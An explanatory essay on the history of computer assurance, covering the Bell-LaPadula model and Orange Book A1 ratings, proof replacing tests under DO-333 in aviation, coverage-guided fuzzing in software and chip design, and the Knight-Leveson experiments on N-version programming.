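The ban on writing down is needed because programs can leak secrets without their users' knowledge. With paper documents, the military trusted cleared people not to copy secrets into unclassified files. But the planner might use a text editor in which someone has hidden instructions to copy the secret route into the cargo schedule, where anyone can read it. Daniel Edwards, an NSA representative on the 1972 panel, introduced the term "Trojan horse" for such a program. The editor can read the route because the planner can, but the kernel won't let it write to the schedule, so nobody has to inspect the editor.

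Bell and LaPadula also proved that if a system starts in a secure state, and every step the kernel allows leads to another secure state, the system can never become insecure. This seemed to make verification manageable, because an evaluator could check the kernel's operations one by one instead of imagining every possible attack. In 1979 Schell told an Air Force audience that a kernel of this kind was "penetration-proof".

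Some programs in real systems couldn't follow the rules. A program that manages printing for everyone has to read Top Secret files and also send unclassified ones to the printer, which breaks the ban on writing down. Designers had to exempt such programs and show separately that each exemption was justified.

Information could also escape through covert channels, which the rules did not cover. For example, most shared systems stop people from changing a file while someone else is reading it. A Trojan horse with access to a secret can open an unclassified file to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0. An accomplice with no clearance reads the message one bit at a time by trying to change the file. Other covert channels used timing, as Spectre did decades later. Designers could slow covert channels down, but removing all of them proved impractical.

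In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory attacked Bell and LaPadula's definition of security by describing a "System Z" that responds to any request by lowering every user and every file to the lowest security level. Anyone can then read any file, but McLean argued that Bell and LaPadula's theorem still holds. Whether this refutes their model is controversial, but it at least shows that a system could pass the proof even though nobody would call it secure.

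### What the top rating required

Proving that a real program obeyed the rules was much harder than writing them down. In 1973 SRI International, a research institute in California, started work on a Provably Secure Operating System, or PSOS. Its specification filled 400 pages. Seven years later the project's report suggested that the P might stand for "potentially", since most of the proof work remained. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified 35 to 40 per cent of a kernel for the Unix operating system but never finished. Autodin II, a military network whose designers had promised a kernel and formal verification, led to a court fight over what "formal specification" meant. The network fell two and a half years behind schedule, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 1982.

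Some of this work eventually reached chip designers. SRI's early proofs relied on a theorem prover by Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, and AMD used that prover's successor, ACL2, on the K5 processor in the 1990s.

The Orange Book came out in August 1983, and the Department of Defense reissued it as a formal standard in December 1985. It set out ratings for commercial products, so that officials could buy secure computers off the shelf instead of commissioning their own. The ratings ran from D, for products that failed, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. In the C classes, users decided who could see their files. From B1 upwards, the system also had to enforce rules based on security levels.

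An A1 system had the same security features as a B3 system. The extra work went into evidence that the features were right. For an A1 rating, the manufacturer had to:

1. Write a mathematical model of the security policy and prove it consistent with its axioms.
2. Write a formal specification of what the kernel and other trusted parts do.
3. Show that the specification agrees with the model, by formal proof where suitable tools exist.
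4. Show informally that the hardware and software match the specification.
5. Use formal methods to look for covert channels.

The proof therefore covered the design but not the code. Drafts of the Orange Book included a higher class, A2, that required proof of the source code. The published version reduced this class to a short section on future possibilities.

One reason was that few people could do the work. In 1987 two specialists, using one of the few completed projects as a benchmark, estimated that a highly trained person could verify perhaps 2 to 6 lines of code a day. They thought there were probably fewer than 200 such people. The first system to earn an A1 rating, Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP), had about 10,000 lines of code in its kernel and about 10,000 more lines of trusted software outside it. At 2 to 6 lines a day, proving the kernel alone would have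 taken roughly 7 to 20 person-years.

In 1985 Boyer and Moore attacked the compromise, writing that a program with a verified design deserves no trust until someone shows that the program follows the design. They called it a "travesty of mathematical proof" when one team wrote the code while an unrelated team wrote the specification and proved it secure. They accused the Department of Defense of publishing standards "authorizing this nonsense".

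Peter Neumann, who had worked on PSOS, thought proving designs was a sensible use of limited effort. He argued that by the time anyone had proved a whole system, the manufacturer would be three or four versions further on, and that code proofs were "absolutely irrelevant if the specifications were wrong". He wanted to use proof to find flaws in the design rather than to certify that the finished product had none.

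Intel's Core i7 project partly supports Neumann, since most of the bugs that the proofs missed came from incorrect specifications. But Intel's proofs covered the actual circuit, and Intel reran them as the design changed. Nobody in 1985 had tools that could do this for an operating system. Neumann's approach was probably the better way to improve a design on a small budget. But Boyer and Moore's objection is more serious for someone deciding whether to trust the finished product, because attackers exploit the code.

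### Secrecy, tools and export controls

The NSA was the obvious agency to evaluate secure computers, since it already protected the government's classified communications. But its communications security experts were used to telling manufacturers exactly what to build and insisting on strict classification. Secrecy made sense for codes, because even the general design of an encryption machine could help an enemy.

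Computer security had developed largely among academics, who needed to publish. They also hoped to prove that nobody could break into a system, whereas code makers settled for a very low probability that anyone would break a code. George Jelen, an NSA officer, pointed out that if the computer security researchers succeeded, keeping the system secret would have no benefit.

Stephen Walker, who ran the Pentagon's computer security programme, wanted evaluators to work openly and to persuade companies rather than give them orders. In 1980 he proposed putting them in the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, pounded the desk and threatened to go to the President. Inman then offered to put an evaluation centre inside the NSA but run it differently from communications security, an arrangement he had already agreed privately with Walker's boss.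 The centre opened in 1981, but its independence didn't last. The NSA merged its computer and communications security work in 1985, and by 1990 it had absorbed the centre's research and evaluation.

The centre also controlled which proof tools a manufacturer could use for an A1 rating, and it endorsed three sets. Once endorsed, each set had to run on Multics, the time-sharing system the centre used, although researchers were by then moving to stand-alone machines. Converting the tools took a great deal of work and did not improve them. Endorsement also brought them under export controls, which limited who could see or use them. Walker told the NSA's managers that their own people were killing the technology.

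Walker had long opposed the NSA's way of working, so he was not a neutral witness. But the tools clearly needed more development than they got. According to a 1985 account of the SCOMP proof, they were often very slow, hard to use and unable to process a complex specification completely, so people had to do much of the analysis by hand.

### Training the two teams together

The System Development Corporation, a contractor that had worked on Autodin II, ran into the separation that Boyer and Moore complained about. The company first gave formal specifications to ordinary programmers, who couldn't understand them. It then hired skilled mathematicians to do the formal work while the programmers wrote the code. The programmers finished first. Their code no longer matched the design, and nobody had updated the design documents, so the mathematicians worked out the specification from the code.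 By then, the proofs were too late to influence the program.

The company tried something different with Blacker, a set of devices for securing the Defense Data Network, which it began developing in 1984. Programmers took classes in the formal notation, and the proof specialists learned the programming tools and methods. The specialists also had to check all the specifications and design documents, and later the code. They spent many hours reading and found problems early.

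Blacker received an A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation. Clark Weissman, who described the project, still called the proof work an art. The team wrote and proved each specification about three times on average before it had the right amount of detail. Weissman was describing a project he had worked on, and the company's tools had also improved since Autodin II, so the joint training may not be the only reason the project succeeded. But the training did address the specific failure of the earlier projects, in which the people doing the proofs had no influence on the code.

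Joint training in computer security and communications security did not unite the two fields. The Blacker team proved nothing about the system's communications security functions because it had no practical example of how to specify them formally.

### Too few buyers

Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP systems and never broke even on them. When the company planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would add at most 5 per cent to the market for a B3 system. Honeywell dropped the formal work and aimed for B3.

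Digital Equipment Corporation, a large computer manufacturer, got further before giving up. It started planning a security kernel for its VAX computers in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984, but full external field tests did not begin until late 1989. The developers were confident of an A1 rating, but by then the hardware was old, the system did not support Ethernet networks, and many customers had moved from time-sharing to workstations. Export controls would have made it hard to sell even to close NATO allies. Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled the project because the market looked too small, though some of the developers disagreed.

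The rating process helped keep the market small. Evaluation could take years, so A1 systems were expensive and already out of date when they went on sale. Government buyers would ask for strong security, then waive the requirement and choose something cheaper and newer. Banks added little demand because they cared more about unauthorized changes to data than about disclosure, and they had no system of clearances for the rules to enforce.

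In the late 1980s the evaluation centre turned to a more modest goal, with the slogan "C2 by '92". Lipner's table lists 76 evaluations from 1984 to 1998, including repeat evaluations of the same product. Of these, 32 were at C2, 28 at B1 and only four at A1.

The work needed for proof alone does not explain this. Intel's proofs for the Core i7 took about as much work as the highest estimate for SCOMP's kernel, but Intel could spread the cost over sales of a mass-market processor and cut back on testing. The manufacturer of an A1 system had very few sales and still had to do all the security testing that B3 required.

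### Aviation lets proof replace tests

Aircraft software has to meet a standard called DO-178. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. Under the 1992 edition, DO-178B, a company could add proofs to its tests but had trouble getting credit for them. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) records users' complaints that the standard had no objective criteria for judging a proof. A committee that included people from Airbus and NASA drafted new guidance, which in late 2011 became DO-333, a supplement to the new edition, DO-178C.

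DO-333 lets a manufacturer replace some tests with proofs. At Airbus, where engineers call this "unit proof", it works as follows:

1. An engineer writes a contract for each small piece of the program, called a function. The contract specifies what the function can assume about its inputs and what must be true of its outputs. For example, if a function limits how far a rudder can turn, its contract might require the output to stay between −20 and 20 degrees.
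2. Another step produces the function's code in the programming language C.
3. A proof tool tries to show that the code meets the contract for every permitted input.
4. Engineers check that the compiler, which translates the C code into machine instructions, has preserved what they proved.

This goes further than an A1 proof, which stopped at the design. It also raises a question about coverage, which testers of aircraft software have to measure because gaps can reveal missing tests, missing requirements and code that has no purpose. A proof doesn't execute anything, so DO-333 replaces this measurement with four other checks. Engineers must show that:

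- they have fully verified every requirement and justified every assumption behind the proofs;
- the requirements specify an output for all possible inputs;
- data flows only where the design intends;
- the program contains no code that serves no requirement, which they check by review or by analysis other than formal proof.

None of these checks can find every missing requirement. Moy and Ledinot note that errors in systems already in service tend to be in the requirements rather than the code.

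Airbus was using unit proof before DO-333 existed. It began moving proof tools from research to its software teams in 2001, and had to agree with the certification authorities on treating proof as an alternative way to comply with DO-178B. It has since used proofs instead of some tests for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. DO-333 later gave other companies a way to do the same without negotiating from scratch.

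Dassault, which makes business jets, has experimented since 2004 with proving that its flight control software can cope with abnormal inputs. Setting up the analysis takes about a person-month and then saves about a person-month of manual checking with each new release, so the first release brings no net saving. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* describes another attempt to spread the method. NASA expected companies to need more guidance than the DO-333 supplement gave them, so in 2012 it commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to prepare worked examples.

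By 2018 Airbus was introducing a system that let engineers choose between proof and testing for each function, using the same formal requirements for both. Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues report in *Formalise to automate* that, on a small but real example, proof could handle about 90 per cent of the code. About 90 per cent of those proofs ran automatically once engineers had supplied some facts about the program's loops. Airbus was using the system on two medium-sized projects but had no definite measurements of productivity. Its engineers expected to halve the cost of design and unit verification, while the company's target was a 75 per cent saving.

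## Random test generation in chip design, software and security

Engineers still test most systems rather than prove them correct, even at companies such as Intel and Airbus that have replaced some tests with proofs. But people can write only so many tests by hand, and they tend to write the ones that come to mind. Testers in several fields therefore started using programs to generate many inputs, partly or wholly at random. Chip designers call this constrained random verification, programmers call it property-based testing, and security researchers call it fuzzing. Dan Luu, an engineer who moved from chips to software, writes in *Given that we spend little effort on testing, how should we test software?* that people at the hardware company where he worked called it testing, because it was the default.

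### Three separate beginnings

IBM built its first random generator for processor tests in the mid-1980s. *Test Program Generation for Functional Verification of PowerPC Processors in IBM* (Aharon, Goodman and colleagues, 1995) describes a later version that about a hundred designers and test engineers used every day. IBM had a strong incentive to find bugs early because a trial version of a processor cost between $150,000 and $1 million to manufacture.

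The generator wrote short programs for the processor to run. It contained a model of the processor's instructions, which kept the programs valid, and test engineers' knowledge of where bugs tend to occur. For example, a processor has to record whether the result of an addition is zero, so the engineers had the generator pick random pairs of numbers that add up to zero. Two 32-bit numbers chosen independently at random would add up to zero about once in four billion tries. Each program ran on a simulation of the chip and on separate software that worked out the correct results, and any difference between the two pointed to a bug.

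This method found between 450 and 600 bugs in each of the first three designs, and all three chips worked the first time IBM manufactured them. An earlier IBM processor, which engineers had tested with an older generator, needed five times as much simulation. However, this comparison is between different chips and comes from the new generator's developers.

Other chip companies could soon buy similar tools. Cadence's *Why Do We Need a Verification Language?* (2016) dates the public launch of one of them, Specman, to the 1996 Design Automation Conference. Specman came with a special language, e, for describing tests. The maker of a USB controller wrote on the trade site Design & Reuse that it switched to random test generation because customers still found bugs in unusual combinations of conditions, even though its hand-written tests had exercised more than 98 per cent of the lines in the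 design. SystemVerilog and UVM later made the method standard. In *A Personal History of Functional Verification* (2016), a verification engineer who blogs as tomacadence says the change took some effort because testers had to learn object-oriented programming.

Fuzzing began after a thunderstorm added stray characters to the commands that Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin was sending from home over a telephone line. He was surprised that these characters crashed common programs, and in 1988 he set his students the project of crashing more of them. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1990) report in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* that they could crash 25 to 33 per cent of the utility programs on every version of the Unix operating system they tried. They needed no specification, because no input should make a program crash.

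Some of Unix's developers already knew about the problem. In a message that McVoy (2022) quotes, Douglas McIlroy recalls that Dennis Ritchie, who co-created Unix, once fed a 2,000-character line to every program in a standard directory. Many crashed, but nobody was surprised and "nobody was moved to fix the offenders".

The third version came from researchers in functional programming. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) presented a testing tool for the language Haskell. The programmer states a property that should be true of every input, such as "x + y equals y + x for all whole numbers", and QuickCheck tries random values to find a counterexample. Other programmers have since rewritten the tool for around 40 languages.

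The three groups seem to have had little contact. The earlier generators that Aharon and colleagues mention were all for processors, and Miller got the idea from a noisy phone line. According to Luu, the QuickCheck paper justifies random testing by comparing it with partition testing, an established software method that divides inputs into classes and tries some from each. This evidence is circumstantial, and some of these people may have known about the others' work. Other methods did cross from software to chip design. According to another article on Design & Reuse, chip designers adopted code coverage and automatic checks for coding errors in the early 1990s, after they began describing chips in text that looked much like a program.

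### How feedback finds rare faults

Early fuzzers generated each input without regard to what had happened before. Modern ones mostly use coverage as a guide. Abarajithan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: You Find What You Seek*, explain the method with a program that reads PDF files:

1. The fuzzer starts with a few ordinary PDF files.
2. It picks one and changes some of its bytes at random.
3. It opens the new file in the reader and records which parts of the reader's code run.
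4. If the file has reached new code, the fuzzer adds it to the collection. Otherwise it discards the file.
5. It saves any file that crashes the reader, then returns to step 2.

The best-known fuzzer of this kind is American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL, which Michal Zalewski released in 2013. AFL labels every block of code with a random number. When the program moves from one block to another, AFL halves the first label, combines it with the second to get a position in a table, and adds one to the count there. Because of the halving, a move from A to B usually gets a different position from a move from B to A. Two unrelated moves can share a position, so the counts are imperfect, but keeping them takes very little time. Zalewski argued that users are worse off with a technique that makes a fuzzer ten times more likely to find a bug but a hundred times slower.

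An example adapted from Luu shows how much feedback can help. Suppose a program fails only when 64 particular bits of its input are all 1. A random search without feedback has one chance in 2^64 on each try, so it needs about 1.8 × 10^19 tries, which would take nearly 600 years at a billion tries a second.

Now suppose that the program checks the bits in order and stops at the first 0. The fuzzer starts with 64 zeros and flips one randomly chosen bit at a time. It keeps a change only if the program gets further than before. At first only a flip of the first bit helps. The chance of picking that bit is 1 in 64, so it takes 64 tries on average. The second bit then takes another 64 tries, and so on, which gives a total of

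64 × 64 = 4,096 tries.

This calculation assumes that the feedback registers every correct bit. AFL's would not, because AFL groups counts together and treats four repeats of a loop the same as seven. The calculation also assumes that the program checks the bits separately. If it compared all 64 in a single operation, feedback would be useless because there would be no partial success to record. However, real fuzzers try values that often cause trouble as well as single flips. Luu wrote a small test generator that used AFL's rules for choosing such values, and it hit the fault before the coverage feedback had any effect.

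Fuzzing has worked very well on real software. Abarajithan and colleagues report that OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for open-source projects, has helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects.

### Why many programmers still write tests by hand

On the hardware projects Luu knew, hand-written tests took between 1 and 25 per cent of the testing effort and found a much smaller share of the bugs. On most of the software projects he saw, people wrote nearly all the tests by hand, even where random testing would have been easy. Hardware companies kept thousands of machines generating and running tests, while programmers thought a few hours on one machine was a lot.

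Luu's first explanation is cost. Software bugs are easier to fix, so it makes sense to avoid testing methods that are expensive to set up. Harrison explains the scarcity of proof in software in much the same way. But Luu thinks habit explains most of the difference. As far as he could tell, people wrote tests by hand because it had not occurred to them that there was an alternative, not because they had compared the costs. Expectations differed too. Hardware teams expected to catch every serious bug before release and investigated their testing when one escaped, whereas software teams tended to assume that some would get through.

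He also retells a story from John Hughes, one of QuickCheck's inventors. Engineers had spent more than a month looking for a fault in the storage layer beneath a database. With QuickCheck, they found five bugs in less than a day. Each one appeared in a database with a single record, after at most five function calls. Hughes chose a story that favours his own tool, but it shows that a fault can look complicated in use and still have a simple trigger.

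In 2026 Luu added a note saying that his essay had persuaded almost nobody. He had also sat down with a few people, for an hour or less each time, and written a fuzzer with them, and they all kept using the technique. He believes he taught them only that it could be done.

If he is right, this supports the habit explanation over the cost explanation, since an hour with a colleague doesn't change what a software bug costs. But the evidence is one practitioner's recollection of a few people who had agreed to spend an hour on fuzzing and were probably more open to it than most of his readers. He gives no numbers, and he himself judged whether the sessions worked.

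*Two kinds of testing*, a post on the software blog Made of Bugs, suggests another reason, which has little to do with habit. Some people test to find out whether a program is correct, and for them any new bug is a success. Others run tests after every change to check that it has not broken anything. For the second group, an old bug that a random test reveals is a nuisance, because it holds up a programmer who did not cause it and may not know how to fix it. These tests also have to be fast, while fuzzing a large project can take years of computer time. The blog recommends running the slow search separately and adding to the quick tests any input that causes a failure, so that a team can use both methods. A team that only replaced its hand-written tests with random ones might well regret it.

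Some hardware tools would not suit software. IBM's SixthSense combines random simulation with formal proof, and Luu understood that a team had worked on it for more than a decade. A hardware test can take minutes, hours or even days to run, so it is worth using a lot of computing time to choose a good one. A software test may take a fraction of a second, so a tool that took as long to choose each one would run far fewer tests and might find fewer bugs.

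### Software fuzzers return to chip design

Chip researchers used coverage to guide test generation before AFL existed. In 2001, for example, one group used a genetic algorithm to evolve random programs that would exercise more of a processor. Few companies adopted such methods. *Fuzzing Hardware Like Software* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the work of building a way to record coverage, and a test generator to go with it, for each new design. Software fuzzers were ready-made tools that already did much of this work.

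The first attempt to adapt AFL to hardware, according to *Lyra* (2025), was RFUZZ, which dates from 2018. RFUZZ inserted extra circuitry into the design to record coverage, and it worked only with designs in certain less common languages. Trippel and colleagues, some of whom worked on Google's OpenTitan security chip, instead turned the chip into a program and gave that to an ordinary software fuzzer:

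1. An open-source tool called Verilator translates the chip design into C++, a common programming language.
2. The compiler adds AFL's coverage recording, as it would for any other program.
3. A small program called a harness reads AFL's random bytes as instructions to wait, to read from an address or to write a value to one. It sends these to the simulated chip over the bus, the shared connection through which the parts of a chip communicate.
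4. If the chip breaks one of the rules that engineers have written for it, the simulation crashes on purpose, so that AFL records a failure.

The harness works with any design that uses the same kind of bus, which removes much of the work that had deterred companies. The bus functions took 380 lines of code, including debugging code.

| Designs | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 480 digital locks, generated for the experiment | Constrained random testing | Fuzzing opened medium and large locks more than 100 times faster |
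| Four peripherals, three small processors and a signal-processing circuit | RFUZZ | 26.7 per cent better line coverage on average after 24 hours |
| Five parts of OpenTitan | No other method | Fuzzing found five known bugs, four within ten minutes and the last in just under ten hours |

The comparison with RFUZZ is the most convincing of the three, because Trippel and colleagues used the designs from RFUZZ's evaluation and compared their worst results with RFUZZ's best.

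The locks are much less typical of real chips. Each one opens only after a sequence of correct codes, so feedback helps in the same way as in the 64-bit example. A lock with seven four-bit codes has 16^7, or about 268 million, sequences. If the feedback registers each correct code and the fuzzer guesses only the next one, it needs about 7 × 16 = 112 guesses. The random tests also contained nothing like the expert knowledge in IBM's generator. The experiment therefore shows that feedback beats blind guessing on a suitable problem, but not that it beats constrained random verification as a good chip team would practise it.

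In the OpenTitan experiment, the researchers already knew about all five bugs. They had planted four, taken from a hardware hacking competition, and other people had reported the fifth. They also wrote the rules that exposed the bugs. The results show that the fuzzer could reach these bugs quickly, but not how many it would find in a design whose bugs nobody knew about.

### What did not carry over

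A software fuzzer can detect many serious bugs because they crash the program. A chip design that gives a wrong answer in simulation keeps running, as *Logic Solver Guided Directed Fuzzing for Hardware Designs* (2025) points out in criticising methods that treat hardware as software. To detect the error, someone has to supply a reference model or write rules that the design must satisfy. Chip designers therefore could not benefit from fuzzing's greatest convenience, that it can start without a specification.

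Coverage was also harder to transfer. RFUZZ checked whether each multiplexer, a switch that selects one of two signals, had been in both positions. Four such switches can all go from 0 to 1 and back in three clock cycles, which counts as complete coverage. But Abarajithan and colleagues calculate that over ten cycles the same four switches can go through 2^40, or about a trillion, different sequences of positions. Chip engineers usually work from a test plan that lists the situations they care about, such as a forbidden request to a protected address. A fuzzer can improve its multiplexer score without producing any of these situations.

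Ma, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap between Hardware Fuzzing and Industrial Verification*, say this is why industry engineers often show little interest in new coverage measures. They also doubt that companies would accept Verilator's translation, because it is hard to guarantee that the translated software behaves exactly like the original design. They conclude that companies need fuzzers that work with their existing simulators and test plans.

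Slow simulation is only part of what makes hardware fuzzing slow. When Ma and colleagues timed a hardware fuzzer on two designs, collecting coverage and altering inputs took more than 90 per cent of its time with short inputs and over half with longer ones. Simulators produce detailed coverage reports for engineers to read after a long run, whereas a fuzzer needs only a list of counts, but needs it thousands of times. With a simpler coverage interface and a faster way of altering inputs, the fuzzer ran 12.7 times faster on average. With 64 threads it ran 361 times faster. The researchers made these changes to Verilator because they had no access to the source code of commercial simulators, so companies will not benefit unless the makers of those simulators do something similar.

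Other researchers avoid slow simulation by running the design on a reprogrammable chip, as *Lyra* does, or by testing finished processors. A finished processor runs at full speed, but testers can see little of its internal state. *SoK: ARCUS* (Murali, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) describes fuzzers that search such processors for instructions missing from the manual. One of these, Sandsifter, found 3,961,284 undocumented instructions by trying about 937 million. Its successor, SkipScan, found the same ones in about 242 million tries by using the rules of the instruction format to skip many candidates. *Fuzzilicon* (2025) brings coverage guidance to finished x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, by using their microcode.

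One study casts doubt on whether coverage feedback helps hardware fuzzers find bugs. In *Encarsia*, Bölcskei, Solt and colleagues (2025) studied 177 bugs in open-source processors and found that they could represent them as wrong conditions or wrong assignments in the design. They built a tool that automatically adds such errors and proves that each one has a visible effect, then tested several fuzzers on three processors with planted bugs. The fuzzers left large parts of the designs untested, often missed bugs and sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. According to Abarajithan and colleagues, two of the fuzzers found the same bugs with coverage feedback on or off, but changing the starting programs changed which bugs they found. Thomas et al. (2025) cite the same study as evidence that fuzzers without coverage feedback find processor bugs faster.

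So for processors, good starting programs may matter more than the feedback that made AFL successful. *Cascade* (Solt, Ceesay-Seitz and Razavi, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, also suggests this, because it found that existing processor fuzzers wrote programs that were either too simple or mostly never executed. IBM's engineers had put most of their effort into this problem thirty years earlier, when they filled their generator with knowledge about which programs were worth running.

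Feedback may still help in other parts of a chip. Abarajithan and colleagues reviewed 52 hardware fuzzers and found few comparisons with modern constrained random verification. One exception was NoCFuzzer, which tests the network that connects the parts of a large chip. Its developers ran both methods in the same UVM environment with the same coverage targets. Constrained random testing covered an easy set of targets faster, but the fuzzer covered harder ones that constrained random testing did not reach in the time available. The fuzzer's performance depended heavily on the harness. In one version, each altered byte affected several queues in the network at once, and the fuzzer did worse than random testing.

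*SymbFuzz* (Miftah, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) also builds on UVM, so that companies can add it to their existing tests. When random inputs stop reaching anything new, the fuzzer calculates which inputs would lead to an unexplored state. It found 14 bugs that earlier fuzzers had missed, including a vulnerability in OpenTitan, and reached its coverage up to 6.8 times faster than random testing with UVM.

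QuickCheck has also been used in chip design. RISC-V International's *TestRIG* (2025) describes a system that uses it to send random instructions to a processor and a formal model of the same instruction set, then compares the results. When they differ, QuickCheck removes instructions one at a time to find a shorter sequence that still fails. In one example where addition was deliberately broken, this reduced five instructions to two. Over thousands of failures, the median length after shortening was three instructions, while the median test from riscv-dv, a widely used random generator, had 15,339. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first describes shortened failures and the second whole tests, but a failure is much easier to debug in three instructions than in thousands.

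Despite this research, Abarajithan and colleagues judge that industry has only begun to adopt hardware fuzzing. The makers of chip design software have started adding feedback to constrained random tools. A 2024 patent from Synopsys describes using past coverage to choose new tests, and products from Cadence and Siemens learn which inputs tend to improve coverage. Engineers can use these tools with their existing simulators, test plans and reference models, without learning how a software fuzzer works.

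## Redundancy borrowed from hardware for software

Fuzzers still found bugs after researchers moved them from software to chips, although coverage guided them less well there. Voting moved from hardware to software and lost more of its effectiveness. Engineers had long protected computers against broken parts by running three copies of a circuit and using the majority's answer. In 1977 Algirdas Avizienis and L. Chen proposed doing the same with programs. Separate teams would each write a version from the same specification, the computer would run them all, and a voter would pick the most common answer. They called this N-version programming, where N is the number of versions.

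The idea spread quickly. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes how, by the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg in Sweden. If the two programs gave different results, the Airbus system disconnected itself and the railway signals turned red. Avizienis also hoped to save money by building one very reliable system from versions that had not been fully tested.

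Voting among redundant copies works for hardware because parts wear out at different times. If the copies have separate housings and power supplies, a worn part in one is almost no evidence that the others are worn. Software fails because of human mistakes rather than wear, and people working separately can make the same mistake. A NASA-led study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991), therefore warned that the benefits of hardware redundancy do not automatically extend to software.

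### What independence is worth

Suppose each of three versions fails once in 1,000 runs, so that p = 0.001. A majority vote fails when at least two versions fail on the same run. If the failures are independent, the probability is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 0.000003

or about 3 runs in a million. A single version would fail 1,000 times in a million.

If a tenth of each version's failures are common to all three, those failures make the vote fail 100 times in a million runs. Each version also has 900 failures of its own per million runs, and these coincide by chance another 2 or 3 times. The vote therefore fails about 102 times, some 34 times as often as it would if all failures were independent. That is still about a tenth as often as a single version fails, but adding more versions with the same flaw would not bring the figure below 100.

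### Twenty-seven versions of one program

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson, then at the University of California, Irvine, tested the assumption. They had 27 students, nine in Virginia and 18 in Irvine, each write the same Pascal program for a simulated anti-missile system. The program received up to 100 radar points, checked 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fitted inside a circle of a given size, and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

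An earlier experiment had used the same specification and exposed its ambiguities. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other and answered their questions by email. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

The programs that passed then ran on one million random inputs. For each input, the researchers compared 241 results with those of a "gold" program that had already gone through several million tests. They estimated that the million inputs corresponded to about twenty years of real use.

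Most of the 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1 per cent. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post that reworks the figures. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

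They found 45 faults, and about half involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but small angles have nearly equal cosines (0.9998 for 1 degree and 0.9994 for 2 degrees), so a comparison with limited precision can treat different angles as equal. More than one programmer also forgot a case when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at one point between the other two is either 180 degrees or zero, but these programmers checked for only one of these values. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

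The common faults all involved programs from both universities, so they were not peculiar to one university's teaching. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are simply harder than others. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a theory by Eckhardt and Lee that shows how this makes versions fail together more often than independence would predict, even if programmers never influence each other. For example, suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, each version has a 10 per cent chance of failing on any of them, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails once in 1,000 runs overall, and two versions fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or 100 in a million. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on only one in a million.

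Bishop also describes how versions can fail together without containing similar mistakes. Suppose a program raises an alarm if any of several conditions is true. An error in one condition can affect the output only when all the others are false, which happens on the same inputs for every version. If it happens on one input in 100, two versions with unrelated errors will fail together about 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The anti-missile specification contained many such combinations, so Bishop thinks it may have been close to a worst case.

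### The dispute

Avizienis and three of his former students at UCLA, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that the experiment had not tested N-version programming as they practised it. In 1990 Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| The students followed no proper development method, so the programs were poor | The programs failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, less than in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates |
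| 200 tests were too few | The students had already tested their programs; the 200 tests only decided which ones entered the experiment |
| The problem was too small, with a specification of six pages | UCLA's Pascal program had 1,288 lines and theirs averaged 554, so both were small by industry standards |
| The programmers were students working alone on a class project | UCLA used students too, and one Irvine programmer with over ten years' professional experience had failures in common with a Virginia student who had none |
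| A later UCLA experiment found very few identical faults | UCLA counted faults, not the inputs on which versions failed together, so it did not test independence |

Knight and Leveson also pointed out that UCLA's specification was 64 pages long because it prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. This is a difficulty for the method because a voter has to compare results, so the versions must agree on what to calculate and often on intermediate steps.

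Knight and Leveson had the better argument on independence. The NASA-led study of 20 versions, whose team included Kelly, reached the same conclusion. But the critics were right that a stricter process can help. Bishop reports a later flight-control experiment by Lyu in which no fault appeared in more than two of 12 versions, and an average group of three failed about 13 times less often than a single version.

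### How much voting still helps

Knight and Leveson's data show a large benefit from voting. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated how every possible group of three versions would have performed. On average, a majority vote failed about 19 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, it would have failed about 640 times less often. An engineer who assumed independence would still have gained from voting, but would have overestimated the improvement more than thirtyfold.

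The benefit is also hard to predict. In the NASA-led experiment, which simulated various sensor failures, it ranged from about twofold to 64-fold. Les Hatton had argued that several ordinary versions would be more cost-effective than one excellent version, and that their advantage would grow as the versions improved. Littlewood and colleagues found this trend in Knight and Leveson's data when they removed the worst programs, but the opposite trend in NASA's. They concluded that nobody could count on diversity being worth its cost without measuring how often the versions failed together.

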